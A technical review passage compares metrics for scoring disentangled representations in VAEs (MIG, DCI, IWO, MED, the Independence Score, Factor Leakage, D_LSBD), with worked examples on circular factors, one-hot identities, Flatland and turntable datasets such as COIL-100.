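Watters and colleagues say that in practice they care about keeping subspaces such as position and colour separate, not about how the axes are oriented within each one. Rotating the x–y plane is therefore acceptable, but a rotation that mixes position with colour isn't. By the same reasoning, rotating a cosine–sine pair within its plane is harmless, since it only changes which view of the object counts as 0 degrees.

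Some newer methods guarantee this kind of separation. *SplitJEPA* (2026) divides a code into an invariant part and a variant part, and proves that, under its assumptions, training recovers each part up to its own orthogonal transformation (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). MIG could give such a code almost any score, depending on how the axes are oriented.

Carbonneau and colleagues are more permissive. In a thought experiment, they consider the factors disentangled even if rotating the code mixes position with colour. They want a metric that can find the right point of view from which to examine the code. They write that supervision can enforce axis alignment and VAEs encourage it, but most unsupervised methods can't guarantee it.

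Their view is easiest to defend when the user has labels and can use them to find and undo the rotation. Without labels, the user has only the coordinates. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) illustrates this with a code for faces whose three coordinates are azimuth, skin brightness and hair length. After a rotation, a decoder can rebuild the faces just as well, but no single coordinate is interpretable.

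Rolínek and colleagues also explain why VAEs often end up aligned with the axes even though nobody designed them to. The encoder of a VAE adds independent random noise to each coordinate before decoding, and it chooses the amount separately for each one. Because training penalises low noise, the model's total precision is in effect limited, and it does best to use that precision on the coordinates that affect the picture most.

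Take their example of a decoder that turns two coordinates into three outputs, $4x+y$, $-3x+y$ and $5x-y$. Noise with variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ causes an expected squared error of

$$50\sigma_x^2 + 3\sigma_y^2.$$

The budget fixes the product $\sigma_x\sigma_y$. If that product is 1, the smallest possible error is $2\sqrt{150} \approx 24.5$, which the model reaches by giving x much less noise than y. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees and the decoder is changed to compensate, the outputs without noise stay the same. With noise, the factors 50 and 3 become 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest possible error rises to 52.4. Training therefore favours the original orientation.

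In general, the error is lowest when small changes in different coordinates change the picture in perpendicular directions. Principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by perpendicular directions of greatest variance, has the same property. To test this explanation, Rolínek and colleagues trained a β-VAE whose noise could be correlated between coordinates, which removes the preference for particular axes. On dSprites, a standard set of simple 2D shapes, this model scored 0.12 on a variant of MIG, compared with 0.33 for the ordinary β-VAE and 0.09 for an autoencoder without noise.

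This mechanism can fix the axes only if the coordinates affect the picture by different amounts. Moving a white circle sideways changes the pixels exactly as much as moving it up or down, so a VAE has no reason to prefer x and y to the two diagonals. That would explain why the new decoder of Watters and colleagues produced rotated planes for x and y, but always aligned with the axes when the circle varied in x and hue. (The hues covered only 60% of the colour wheel, so the model never had to represent a closed loop.)

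Axis alignment therefore helps anyone who has to read a code without labels, but a VAE's axes follow the size of each effect on the pixels, which may not match the factors an evaluator has in mind. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) contains a later proof that also starts from perpendicular effects. The only remaining freedom is to rescale individual coordinates and apply one fixed rotation, which is treated there as the familiar ambiguity of independent component analysis (separating mixed signals).

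### Scoring the angles between factors

Instead of scoring single coordinates, an evaluator can measure the directions in which the factors change the code, wherever the axes lie.

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) has a simple version for two continuous factors. Let $\partial_x f$ be the direction and speed at which the code $f$ moves when x changes, and $\partial_y f$ the same for y. The score at one position is

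$$1 - \frac{|\partial_x f \cdot \partial_y f|}{|\partial_x f|^2 + |\partial_y f|^2},$$

and the evaluator averages it over a grid of positions. Rotating the code changes none of these products, so an undistorted plane scores 1 at any angle. The scale is misleading, however. Even when x and y move the code in the same direction at the same speed, the score is 0.5, and it can't go lower. A circular factor in its own plane scores 1 too, but a discrete identity has no derivative, so the formula doesn't apply to it.

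Geyer, Torcinovich and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models*, propose a more general score, importance-weighted orthogonality (IWO). It first finds the directions that matter for each factor:

1. A chain of linear layers projects the code from $L$ dimensions to $L-1$, then to $L-2$, and so on down to one.
2. At every stage, a separate nonlinear network predicts the factor from the dimensions that remain. Training all the stages together leads each layer to discard the direction that matters least.
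3. The increase in prediction error when a direction disappears, as a share of the total increase, is that direction's importance $\alpha$.

Each factor now has a set of perpendicular unit directions $b$ with importances that add up to 1. For factors $j$ and $k$,

$$\text{IWO}_{jk} = 1 - \sum_{l,m}\sqrt{\alpha^{(j)}_l\alpha^{(k)}_m}\,\bigl(b^{(j)}_l\cdot b^{(k)}_m\bigr)^2.$$

The result is 1 if the two sets of directions are at right angles, and 0 if the sets have the same directions and importances. A companion score, importance-weighted rank (IWR), applies the entropy formula for DCI completeness to these directions instead of to the coordinates.

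Geyer and colleagues first tested the scores on artificial codes with known answers. In one test, each of five factors was a polynomial of two of the ten coordinates, and no two factors shared a coordinate. A random rotation lowered DCI disentanglement from 0.99 to 0.21 and completeness from 0.69 to 0.15, while IWO stayed at 0.98 and IWR at 0.69. When each factor depended on five of the ten coordinates, so that the factors overlapped, IWO was 0.61 before and after the rotation.

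They then scored 2,160 codes from six kinds of VAE on six datasets, and checked how well each score correlated with the accuracy of simple models that predict the factors from the code. For random forests, which split data along one coordinate at a time, DCI disentanglement usually correlated better with accuracy than IWO did. On dSprites, the average correlation was 0.94 for DCI disentanglement and 0.55 for IWO. IWO had the higher correlation on two datasets, narrowly on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys (0.82 against 0.78), and by a wide margin on Cars3D (0.63 against −0.52).

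For logistic regression, which does not favour any particular axes, IWO's average correlation was between 0.52 and 0.86 on every dataset, while MIG's ranged from −0.70 to 0.86. For small neural networks, IWO correlated positively on five of six datasets. These figures are less solid than 2,160 codes might suggest, because Geyer and colleagues averaged over random seeds before correlating. Each correlation for one model on one dataset therefore rests on six points, one per regularisation strength. Orthogonality without the importance weighting correlated much less well.

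IWO would work for both a circular factor and a one-hot identity. In the 102-coordinate code scored by hand earlier, the circle's plane is at right angles to the identity block, so IWO is 1 and stays 1 however the whole code is rotated. It would also be 1 for the cut angle, since a break in the circle doesn't change the direction of the axis.

IWR is less suitable for these factors. If the circle's two directions are equally important, the circle's IWR is 0.85, the same as its DCI completeness. The one-hot block's IWR would be almost 0 if all its directions were equally important, but without noise they may not be. Projecting the block onto a suitable line gives every object a different value, so a flexible enough network could recognise all 100 objects from that one direction, and IWR would rise towards 1. The score would then depend on which network the evaluator chose.

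### Codes with a thousand coordinates

Cao, Nai and colleagues (2022) loosen a different requirement in *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning*. They studied contrastive models, which learn by giving similar codes to altered copies of the same picture and typically need about 1,000 coordinates. The usual scores become unreliable at that size. The FactorVAE score is too high, and even an untrained network with 1,000 coordinates got 61.4 out of 100 on dSprites, close to many trained VAEs with ten. MIG and SAP are too low, because among so many coordinates the best one rarely stands out from the second best.

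Their replacement is called MED, for mutual information based entropy disentanglement. For each factor $v_j$, the evaluator divides up the information among the coordinates $z_i$:

$$R_{ij} = \frac{I(z_i; v_j)}{\sum_d I(z_d; v_j)}.$$

The rest of MED follows DCI disentanglement but uses these shares instead of the importances, so the evaluator doesn't have to train a predictor. On one 1,000-coordinate model, MED took less than 20 seconds, while DCI with boosted decision trees took more than 14 hours.

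MED has no term for compactness, so it does not penalise encoding orientation as a circle or identity as a one-hot vector, and the perfect code scores 1. But MED still depends on the axes. If the x–y plane is rotated by 45 degrees, both latent coordinates are equally informative about x and y, and MED is 0, as is MIG. Treating position as a single factor with two components would avoid this, but the evaluator would have to decide in advance which factors belong together.

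On dSprites, the contrastive model BYOL scored a MED of 31.3 out of 100, close to the best VAE's 35.8. On Cars3D it scored only 9.7, compared with 33.0 for the best VAE. Cao and colleagues found that information about the type of car and its viewing angle was spread over many of BYOL's coordinates, and they consider both factors extremely hard to represent with only a few. Spreading alone doesn't lower MED, so the low score means much of the information was in coordinates that also carried information about other factors.

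They therefore also report a partial score, top-k MED, which keeps only the $k$ cleanest coordinates for each factor. With $k = 3$, BYOL's score on Cars3D rose to 31.8. With $k = 2$, its score on dSprites rose to 53.7, while the best VAE retrained with 1,000 coordinates scored 16.6. Cao and colleagues conclude that contrastive models contain a well-disentangled subspace even though the whole code is entangled.

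Setting $k = 2$ happens to suit a circular factor, but for a one-hot identity it would keep only two of the 100 coordinates. Those two can identify only two of the objects, yet the score would still be perfect. Top-k MED measures how clean the selected coordinates are but not how much of the factor they contain, so an evaluator would also need to report explicitness for the same selection.

### Scoring blocks of coordinates

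*Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (Dang-Nhu, 2021) scores whole blocks of coordinates. It evaluates models of scenes with several objects, which divide the code into slots, ideally one per object. The evaluator trains a predictor and computes the usual DCI table of importances, with a row for each coordinate and a column for each factor. Adding up the entries for each slot-object pair gives a smaller table, whose row and column entropies give disentanglement and completeness between slots and objects.

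Adding up the same table over matching coordinates across slots shows whether properties such as colour and size are separate within a slot. Without any grouping, the table gives ordinary DCI. The block-level score is more lenient than ordinary DCI only when it is used alone, because Dang-Nhu proves that perfect scores at both the object level and the property level imply a perfect ordinary DCI score. A model with both perfect scores therefore still has one coordinate per property.

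A model may put the same mug in slot 1 for one picture and slot 4 for the next. To handle this, Dang-Nhu's procedure fits a predictor, reorders the slots of each picture to minimise the predictor's error, and repeats. On scenes of 2D shapes, the resulting order matched an order based on the image regions 62% of the time, compared with 0.83% by chance.

The best model on those scenes, GENESIS, scored 90% for disentanglement and 91% for completeness at the object level, and 72% and 60% at the property level. For comparison, completeness would be 57% if each object depended equally on two of five slots.

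GENESIS also divides each slot into a part for the object's outline and a part for its appearance, so Dang-Nhu could use it for a test close to the problem of identity and orientation. The test grouped the factors into intrinsic properties, such as shape and colour, and extrinsic ones, such as position and orientation. The outline part had all the importance for the extrinsic properties. Importance for the intrinsic properties was split between the outline part (0.32) and the appearance part (0.48), because an object's shape affects both. The completeness formula therefore gives a score of 1 for the extrinsic properties and 0.03 for the intrinsic ones.

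An orientation encoded as a circle and an identity encoded as a one-hot vector would both score 1 if each had its own block of coordinates, regardless of the block's size. Rotating the axes within a block should make little difference to the score, because the evaluator sums importance over the block's coordinates, but a rotation across blocks lowers it. Watters and colleagues wanted this distinction between the two kinds of rotation.

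The drawback is that this requires blocks, which GENESIS has by design but an ordinary VAE does not. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) suggests one way to find them, which is to learn a rotation that makes small subspaces as independent of each other as possible and merge any pair that stays dependent. In a toy model with known groups of features, this method recovered good subspaces for the groups without labels.

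## A disc on a wrap-around grid, where each position needs two dimensions

In the circle pictures of Watters and colleagues, x and y each ran between two edges, so one coordinate could represent each. When positions wrap around at the edges, both become circular factors. Flatland is a small simulated world in which a disc moves up, down, left or right in fixed steps and re-enters at the opposite edge when it steps past one. In the version used for the scores below, the picture is 64 pixels wide, the disc has a radius of 15 pixels and each step is 5 pixels, which gives about seven columns and seven rows of positions.

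### A definition based on moves

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) defines disentanglement by how the code changes when something in the world changes, not by which coordinate stores which factor. Its example is an object that moves on a wrap-around grid, as in Flatland, but can also change colour.

The state of the world is the disc's position $w = (x, y)$. A renderer turns the state into a picture, an encoder turns the picture into a code, and $f$ stands for both steps together. The possible moves form a group $G = G_x \times G_y$, where $G_x$ contains the horizontal shifts and $G_y$ the vertical ones. Both are cyclic, because seven steps to the right bring the disc back to where it started. The code is disentangled with respect to this split if it meets three conditions:

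1. Every move has a matching action on codes. For Flatland, there must be a rule that turns any code into the code for "one step right", and applying it seven times must change nothing.
2. The map $f$ is equivariant, so $f(g \cdot w) = g \cdot f(w)$ for every move $g$ and every position $w$.
3. The code space splits into two subspaces, $Z_x$ and $Z_y$. Horizontal moves change only the part of the code in $Z_x$, and vertical moves only the part in $Z_y$.

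The linear form of the definition, LSBD, also requires the rule for each move to be multiplication by a matrix.

Because the conditions allow subspaces of any size and orientation, Higgins and colleagues keep modularity, applied to subspaces, and drop compactness.

Without the linear requirement, the definition is very permissive. A code made of the column and row numbers meets all three conditions, with the rule "add 1, except that 6 becomes 0". So does a code that shuffles the column numbers, because a lookup table can serve as the rule. Whenever every position has its own code, we can use condition 2 to define the action.

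The linear form rules these codes out, since no single multiplication takes 5 to 6 and 6 to 0. For $N$ columns and $N$ rows, the standard solution uses four coordinates:

$$f(x,y) = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi x}{N},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi x}{N},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi y}{N},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi y}{N}\right).$$

A step to the right rotates the first pair by $360°/N$ and does not change the second pair. One-hot codes for the column and the row, with 14 coordinates in all, also pass, because a step only permutes the coordinates and a permutation is linear.

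A one-hot code with a coordinate for each of the 49 cells fails, even though it identifies every position and every move permutes its coordinates. Column sums of the coordinates change only with horizontal moves, and row sums only with vertical moves. Together these sums span only 13 of the 49 dimensions, and the other 36 change with both kinds of move. If the evaluator treats position as one factor instead of two, the same code passes. The result therefore depends on how the evaluator splits position into factors, which the definition doesn't specify. Higgins and colleagues hope agents can discover useful splits by acting in the world and watching what stays the same.

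### What still pictures leave out

Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, proved two theorems about this definition. The first is that still pictures alone don't determine how the moves act. Their example is an agent that changes colour in the order red, green, blue in one world and red, blue, green in another. Both worlds produce the same pictures, but a code and a rule that are equivariant in one are not equivariant in the other. Telling the worlds apart requires transitions, each consisting of a picture, an action and the next picture.

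The theorem also gives a minimum number of alternative worlds, but it is too high for this example. The formula gives five, but three colours can follow each other round a loop in only two orders, so there is only one alternative, which is enough for the argument.

The theorem treats pictures as bare labels, but an encoder can tell from real pictures that neighbouring columns are close, because their discs overlap heavily. Higgins and colleagues trained CCI-VAE, a variant of the β-VAE, on still pictures of their grid and got a code that approximately reproduced the object's position and colour up to scale. The code lost the wrap-around, as one would expect, because discs at opposite edges share almost no pixels and nothing in a still picture marks them as neighbours. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues repaired such a code by training a second network on transitions, which learned the jump from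 one edge to the other, and the resulting code is disentangled, but not linearly.

Their second theorem is that Flatland has no linear disentangled code with two dimensions, apart from the trivial code that is the same everywhere. Suppose the code uses only one coordinate for the disc's x position. A step to the right must then multiply that coordinate by a fixed number $a$. After $N$ steps the disc is back where it started, so $a^N = 1$ unless the coordinate is always zero. The only real solutions are $a = 1$, in which case the coordinate never changes, and, if $N$ is even, $a = -1$.

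The published proof misses the case where moving one step along the grid multiplies a coordinate by −1. On a grid with an even number of columns and rows, the code $((-1)^x, (-1)^y)$ is linear, disentangled and not constant, so the theorem as stated is false. But this code records only whether each position number is odd or even. If every position must have its own code and $N$ is greater than 2, the conclusion holds, and each factor needs at least two dimensions. Because this result relies on linearity, it applies even to a factor with separate values, such as seven columns. The earlier proof that a circle doesn't fit on a line does not cover that case, since it relied on continuity and an encoder for separate values need not be continuous.

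### A model with the right structure

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues found that giving an ordinary model four coordinates was not enough, because CCI-VAE used two for x and y and ignored the others. They therefore built ForwardVAE, which learns from transitions with labelled actions and stores a 4×4 matrix for each of the four actions. In the matrices for left and right, training can change only the 2×2 block that acts on the first two coordinates, and the rest of the matrix leaves the other two unchanged. In the matrices for up and down, training can change only the block that acts on the last two coordinates, and the first two are left unchanged.

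For each transition, the model encodes both pictures and multiplies the first code by the action's matrix. The squared difference between the result and the second code is added to the usual VAE loss. After training on 15,000 transitions, the matrices were close to exact rotations, with a mean squared difference of about $10^{-4}$.

The design of the matrices separates x from y. When Caselles-Dupré and colleagues let training change all 16 entries of each matrix, the actions stayed linear, but changing one coordinate no longer moved the disc along x or y alone, so they concluded that the code was not disentangled. The coordinates alone don't show this, because rotating a disentangled code would have the same effect, and the definition allows such rotations.

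Caselles-Dupré and colleagues tested whether the structure is useful by training random forests to predict which action had occurred between two consecutive codes. ForwardVAE's codes worked best when the forests had to be shallow, and the two-dimensional code worked best when training data were scarce. With enough data and depth, every code reached 100%, and they call the advantage "not very substantial". Tonnaer (2023) reviews this evidence in a thesis, *Linearly Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representations and their Out-of-Distribution Behaviour*, and objects that both methods had already used the actions in training, so predicting them is hardly a separate task.

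### The usual scores on Flatland

*Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation* (Painter, Hare and Prügel-Bennett, 2020) compares ForwardVAE with six standard VAEs, which differ mainly in the penalties they add. Every model had four coordinates, and each score is a mean over three runs.

They first checked that ForwardVAE had the intended structure. For every action and every pair of coordinates, they looked for a rotation that would turn the code before the action into the code after it. *Supplementary Material to Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation* (2020) reports that up and down fitted one pair of coordinates with an error of 0.006, and left and right fitted the other pair with an error of 0.004. Every other combination had an error of at least 0.47, about the typical distance between two codes. The plain VAE's error was never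 below 0.52. Tonnaer and colleagues later retrained ForwardVAE on Flatland ten times and also found nearly perfect structure by their own metric, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{LSBD}}$, though they got no reasonable results from ForwardVAE on their own datasets.

Painter and colleagues introduced the Independence and Factor Leakage scores in the table. DCI here refers only to the disentanglement part of that metric. Lower is better for Factor Leakage, and higher is better for all the other scores.

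| Model | DCI | Modularity | MIG | SAP | Independence | Factor Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForwardVAE | 0.960 | 0.977 | 0.021 | 0.301 | 0.989 | 0.320 |
| VAE | 0.010 | 0.387 | 0.044 | 0.296 | 0.625 | 0.697 |
| β-VAE | 0.221 | 0.698 | 0.087 | 0.620 | 0.808 | 0.539 |
| CC-VAE | 0.113 | 0.530 | 0.056 | 0.475 | 0.542 | 0.624 |
| FactorVAE | 0.090 | 0.767 | 0.084 | 0.404 | 0.766 | 0.506 |
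| DIP-VAE-I | 0.076 | 0.643 | 0.038 | 0.558 | 0.894 | 0.597 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.044 | 0.292 | 0.057 | 0.252 | 0.760 | 0.762 |

ForwardVAE ranks first by a wide margin on DCI and Modularity, but fifth on SAP and last on MIG. Painter and colleagues attribute the low MIG and SAP scores to each factor needing two dimensions.

The exact MIG values mean little, because the β-VAE's 0.087 has a standard deviation of 0.110 and all seven models are below 0.09. But ForwardVAE's score is about what a perfect code would get, which can be checked by hand. Suppose seven columns are spaced evenly around a circle, with the first at angle 0. The sine has seven different values, so it identifies the column. The cosine has only four, because three pairs of columns share a value, so it leaves 6/7 of a bit unresolved out of $\log_2 7 = 2.81$ bits, a gap of 0.31. If the first column is at almost any other angle,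 both coordinates have seven different values and the gap is 0.

SAP is no more stable. With the straight-line fit used earlier for the rotating object, a perfect seven-column code could score anywhere from 0 to 0.66, depending on the angle of the first column. ForwardVAE's score of 0.301 is near the middle of that range, so it doesn't show whether the code is good.

A second model from Painter and colleagues, RGrVAE, also learns from pairs of pictures but without action labels. A small network selects which of several stored matrices produced the change, and training rewards selections that predict the second code well. In one set of runs on Flatland, RGrVAE scored lower than ForwardVAE on DCI (0.814) and Independence (0.905), but higher on MIG (0.096) and SAP (0.500). Painter and colleagues suspect that RGrVAE relies more on single dimensions. If so, it scored higher on MIG and SAP because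 its code moved away from the intended structure.

### The Independence Score

Painter and colleagues based this score on the third condition of the definition, that different kinds of move act on different subspaces. Let $z$ be the code of a picture, $z_a$ the code after a horizontal step $a$, and $z_b$ the code after a vertical step $b$. The differences $z - z_a$ and $z - z_b$ are the directions in which the two steps move the code. If the subspaces are at right angles, so are these directions, and the cosine of the angle between them is zero. For $s$ factors with groups $G_1, \dots, G_s$, the score is

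$$1 - \frac{1}{s!}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i}\ \max_{a \in G_i,\, b \in G_j}\left|\frac{z - z_a}{\lVert z - z_a\rVert}\cdot\frac{z - z_b}{\lVert z - z_b\rVert}\right|.$$

For each pair of factors, the maximum comes from the two moves whose directions are closest to parallel. The evaluator needs only the codes from before and after each move, so rotating the whole code does not change the result.

The score gives sensible results on some of the codes described above. The four-coordinate circle code scores 1, as do separate one-hot codes for the column and the row. In the one-hot code with 49 cells, any two steps from the same cell switch off the same coordinate, so the cosine between their directions is 0.5, and the score is also 0.5.

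But the code made of a column number and a row number also scores 1. Its jump from 6 back to 0 runs along the same axis as every other horizontal step, so it is still at right angles to the vertical steps. The score measures whether the factors are separate, not whether the moves are linear or the code closes into a loop. It is also stricter than the definition in one respect, because it penalises subspaces that meet at an oblique angle and the definition allows them.

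The score also depends on which moves are included. The formula takes the maximum over whole groups, which include the move that does nothing, where it divides zero by zero. Painter and colleagues used only single steps in their experiments, which can hide a failure. Suppose an encoder maps a 64 by 64 grid onto a single plane, with the column as the angle and the row as the distance from the centre. Single steps around the circle are almost at right angles to steps outwards, with a cosine of $\sin(\pi/64) = 0.05$, so the score is 0.95 even though both factors share the same two dimensions. Half-turns run straight through the centre, so including them would raise the cosine to 1 and lower the score to 0. Tonnaer also considers the score specific to this kind of grid and not a general measure of LSBD.

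The factor $1/s!$ looks like a mistake. To average over ordered pairs of factors, one should divide by $s(s-1)$. The two expressions are equal for two factors (both 2) and for three (both 6), but for four factors $s!$ is 24 and there are only 12 pairs. The lowest possible score is then 0.5 instead of 0, and with five factors it is 0.83. (The printed formula also numbers the groups from 0, while the rest of the paper starts at 1.)

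The problem doesn't affect the Flatland scores because they involve only two factors. But Painter and colleagues also tested RGrVAE on dSprites with four factors (horizontal position, vertical position, size and rotation), and report an Independence Score of 0.985, compared with 0.879 for a plain VAE. If they used the formula as printed, dividing by the number of pairs instead would change these scores to 0.970 and 0.758, roughly doubling RGrVAE's lead.

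Across the Flatland models, Painter and colleagues report these rank correlations between Independence and the other scores:

| BetaVAE | Modularity | SAP | MIG | DCI | Factor Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.743 | 0.851 | 0.293 | 0.180 | 0.864 | −0.855 |

They mark the SAP and MIG figures as low-confidence. The negative sign for Factor Leakage means agreement, since lower leakage is better.

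The high correlations are less reliable than they appear. Ranking the seven models by mean score gives a correlation of only 0.5 between Independence and DCI, or 0.2 if ForwardVAE is excluded. The paper also gives different Independence Scores in another table, without explanation. ForwardVAE scores 0.926 there instead of 0.989, and DIP-VAE-I scores 0.655 instead of 0.894. ForwardVAE comes first in both tables, but the order of the other models changes.

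### Factor Leakage

Factor Leakage is Painter and colleagues' revision of MIG for codes that need several dimensions per factor. They measure how much information each coordinate contains about a factor, plot these values as a curve, and average the area under the curve over all factors. MIG uses only the difference between the two most informative coordinates. A factor that leaks into all the coordinates produces a large area.

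They describe the score in words and give no formula. The simplest reading, for a code with $d$ coordinates and a factor $v$, is

$$\text{FL}(v) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{I(v; z_j)}{H(v)}.$$

On this reading, a factor held completely by one of four coordinates scores 0.25, and a circle whose two coordinates each identify the column scores 0.5. Lower scores are better, so the column-number code, padded with two unused coordinates, scores better than the perfect circle code. Factor Leakage removes MIG's sudden drop to zero, but each additional informative coordinate still worsens the score.

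The leakage score also depends on the axes. A general rotation of the four-coordinate circle code makes every coordinate informative about both x and y, so leakage rises, although the code still satisfies LSBD. Tonnaer raises both objections, on the grounds that LSBD doesn't limit the number of dimensions or require subspaces to line up with the coordinates. A code that doesn't depend on the picture has no information to leak, so it gets a perfect 0 unless the calculation rescales the information in some way that the description leaves out.

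On Flatland, Factor Leakage ranks the seven models in the same order as Modularity. ForwardVAE scores best because the standard VAEs spread x and y over even more of their four coordinates than it does. A model that gave each position a single coordinate, and so could not represent the wrap-around linearly, could have beaten ForwardVAE.

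## Objects on a turntable, with identity and circular orientation together

Flatland has two circular factors but only one object. Photographs of different objects on a turntable add the other difficult factor, identity. Tonnaer and colleagues used such photographs in 2022 to test a metric for linear symmetry-based disentanglement (LSBD) and a model trained to achieve it.

The COIL-100 dataset contains photographs of 100 objects against a black background, with 72 views of each, one every 5 degrees. A second dataset contains renderings of 626 airplanes from ModelNet40, a library of 3D models, with each airplane shown in 64 orientations around a vertical axis. The airplanes look more alike than the COIL-100 objects, which include a wooden block and an orange cat.

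Three simpler datasets each have two circular factors and a single object. Square shows a white square that moves horizontally and vertically and wraps around at the edges. Arrow shows an arrow that turns in the plane of the picture and cycles through the hues. Airplane shows an aircraft that turns around a vertical axis and also changes colour. Each factor has 64 values, so each dataset has 4,096 pictures.

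### Undoing each turn

The metric, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{LSBD}}$, requires the evaluator to know how far the object has turned in each picture. If an encoder is equivariant, turning the code of the 90-degree view back by 90 degrees gives the code of the 0-degree view. Doing the same for every view should bring all the codes to a single point. $\mathcal{D}_{\text{LSBD}}$ measures how spread out the codes still are after this, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

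For one circular factor, the calculation has four steps:

1. Average the codes over a full turn, keeping all other factors fixed, and subtract this average from each code. Only the part that changes with orientation remains.
2. Use PCA to find the plane in which these remainders vary most, and project them onto it. Call the projected points $y_n$.
3. Choose a whole number $\omega$ and rotate each point back by $\omega$ times its known angle $\theta_n$.
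4. Measure the average squared distance of the rotated points from their mean. Repeat for every $\omega$ from −10 to 10 and keep the smallest result.

With $R(\alpha)$ for a rotation by $\alpha$ and $N$ for the number of pictures, the score is

$$\mathcal{D} = \min_\omega \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|R(-\omega\theta_n)\,y_n - M_\omega\right|^2, \qquad M_\omega = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}R(-\omega\theta_n)\,y_n.$$

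The frequency $\omega$ is the number of times the code goes round its circle while the object turns once. It has to be a whole number because a full turn brings back the same picture. The PCA step lets the plane lie at any angle to the latent axes.

The average squared distance of points from their mean equals half the average squared distance between pairs of points. $\mathcal{D}_{\text{LSBD}}$ is therefore half the average squared difference between the codes of two views after undoing the turn between them in the code. It directly measures how far the encoder is from equivariance.

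In their formal definition, Tonnaer and colleagues rescale each factor's part of the code so that its average squared length is 1. Each factor then contributes at most 1, and its contribution at the best frequency is $1 - |M_\omega|^2$. They describe the practical score as an average over factors, which could not exceed 1 on this scale. But their tables contain values up to 1.905 for datasets with two factors. These values appear to be sums over the two factors, with a maximum of 2. If so, a score of 0.6 on Square corresponds to about 0.3 on COIL-100.

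Four views of one object are enough to show the arithmetic. One encoder uses the cosine and sine of the angle, and the other uses the cut angle, which numbers the views 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a single axis. Subtracting the average gives −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and adding a second coordinate of 0 places these values in a plane. The table shows both codes after they are rotated back with $\omega = 1$.

| View | Circle code | Rotated back | Cut code | Rotated back |
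|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1.5, 0) | (−1.5, 0) |
| 90° | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| 180° | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) |
| 270° | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (0, 1.5) |

The circle code has no spread, so it scores 0. The rotated cut codes have mean (−0.5, 0.5) and an average squared distance of 0.75 from it. Dividing by the code's average squared length, 1.25, gives 0.6. Other frequencies don't lower the score, which is 0.8 for $\omega = 2$ and 1 for $\omega = 0$.

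With 64 views, the cut angle scores 0.70 and the cosine alone scores 0.5. MIG reverses the ranking of the circle and the cut angle.

In *A Metric for Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, Pérez Rey, Tonnaer and colleagues (2020) ran a similar check on an earlier version of the metric. They encoded two angles directly as cosines and sines and got a score of practically zero, even after applying a random linear transformation to the code. The score should stay that low after such a transformation, because the LSBD definition allows subspaces at oblique angles and circles stretched into ellipses.

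### A circle for orientation and five coordinates for identity

Tonnaer and colleagues turned this metric into a training method, LSBD-VAE. It builds on the diffusion VAE, which can place latent variables on a closed surface or curve. For a circle, the encoder outputs a two-dimensional vector and divides it by its length, giving a point on the unit circle. The diffusion VAE then takes a short random walk along the circle from that point, whereas an ordinary VAE adds Gaussian noise to the code.

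For COIL-100 and the ModelNet40 airplanes, the code has seven coordinates. Two give the point on the circle, which is meant to represent orientation. The other five form an ordinary VAE code for identity, like the five-dimensional embedding in the hand calculation.

The circle gives orientation somewhere to go, but nothing yet makes the model use it. LSBD-VAE therefore also trains on batches of pictures with known turns between them. For a batch of $M$ views with circle codes $z_m$, the extra loss is

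$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LSBD}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left|R(-\theta_m)\,z_m - \bar z\right|^2,$$

where $\bar z$ is the mean of the rotated codes, moved outwards onto the circle. Apart from that adjustment and the fixed frequency of 1, this is the metric itself. The decoder doesn't receive each view's own code either. It receives $\bar z$ rotated forward by the known angle, so it learns to draw the object from evenly spaced points on the circle.

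On COIL-100 and the airplanes, each batch contains every view of one object. Tonnaer specifies in his thesis that the loss applies to the circle, so it does not directly penalize variation with orientation in the other five coordinates.

### Scores on objects that turn

On COIL-100 and the ModelNet40 airplanes, Tonnaer and colleagues calculated $\mathcal{D}_{\text{LSBD}}$ separately for each object and averaged the results. The table gives means over ten runs for five of their models. CC-VAE was the best of the ordinary VAEs on this metric. The Quessard model (Quessard, Barrett and Clements, 2020) learns from image sequences to represent actions as rotation matrices. Here and below, DCI refers only to its disentanglement score.

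| Dataset | Model | $\mathcal{D}_{\text{LSBD}}$ (lower is better) | FactorVAE | DCI | MIG | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL-100 | VAE | 0.463 | 0.674 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.986 |
| COIL-100 | CC-VAE | 0.406 | 0.723 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.985 |
| COIL-100 | Quessard | 0.396 | 0.780 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.973 |
| COIL-100 | LSBD-VAE, no labels | 0.515 | 0.739 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.982 |
| COIL-100 | LSBD-VAE, all labels | 0.112 | 0.655 | 0.029 | 0.013 | 0.802 |
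| ModelNet40 | VAE | 0.393 | 0.838 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.415 |
| ModelNet40 | CC-VAE | 0.281 | 0.818 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.567 |
| ModelNet40 | Quessard | 0.134 | 0.727 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.563 |
| ModelNet40 | LSBD-VAE, no labels | 0.731 | 0.863 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.538 |
| ModelNet40 | LSBD-VAE, all labels | 0.041 | 0.990 | 0.052 | 0.020 | 0.947 |

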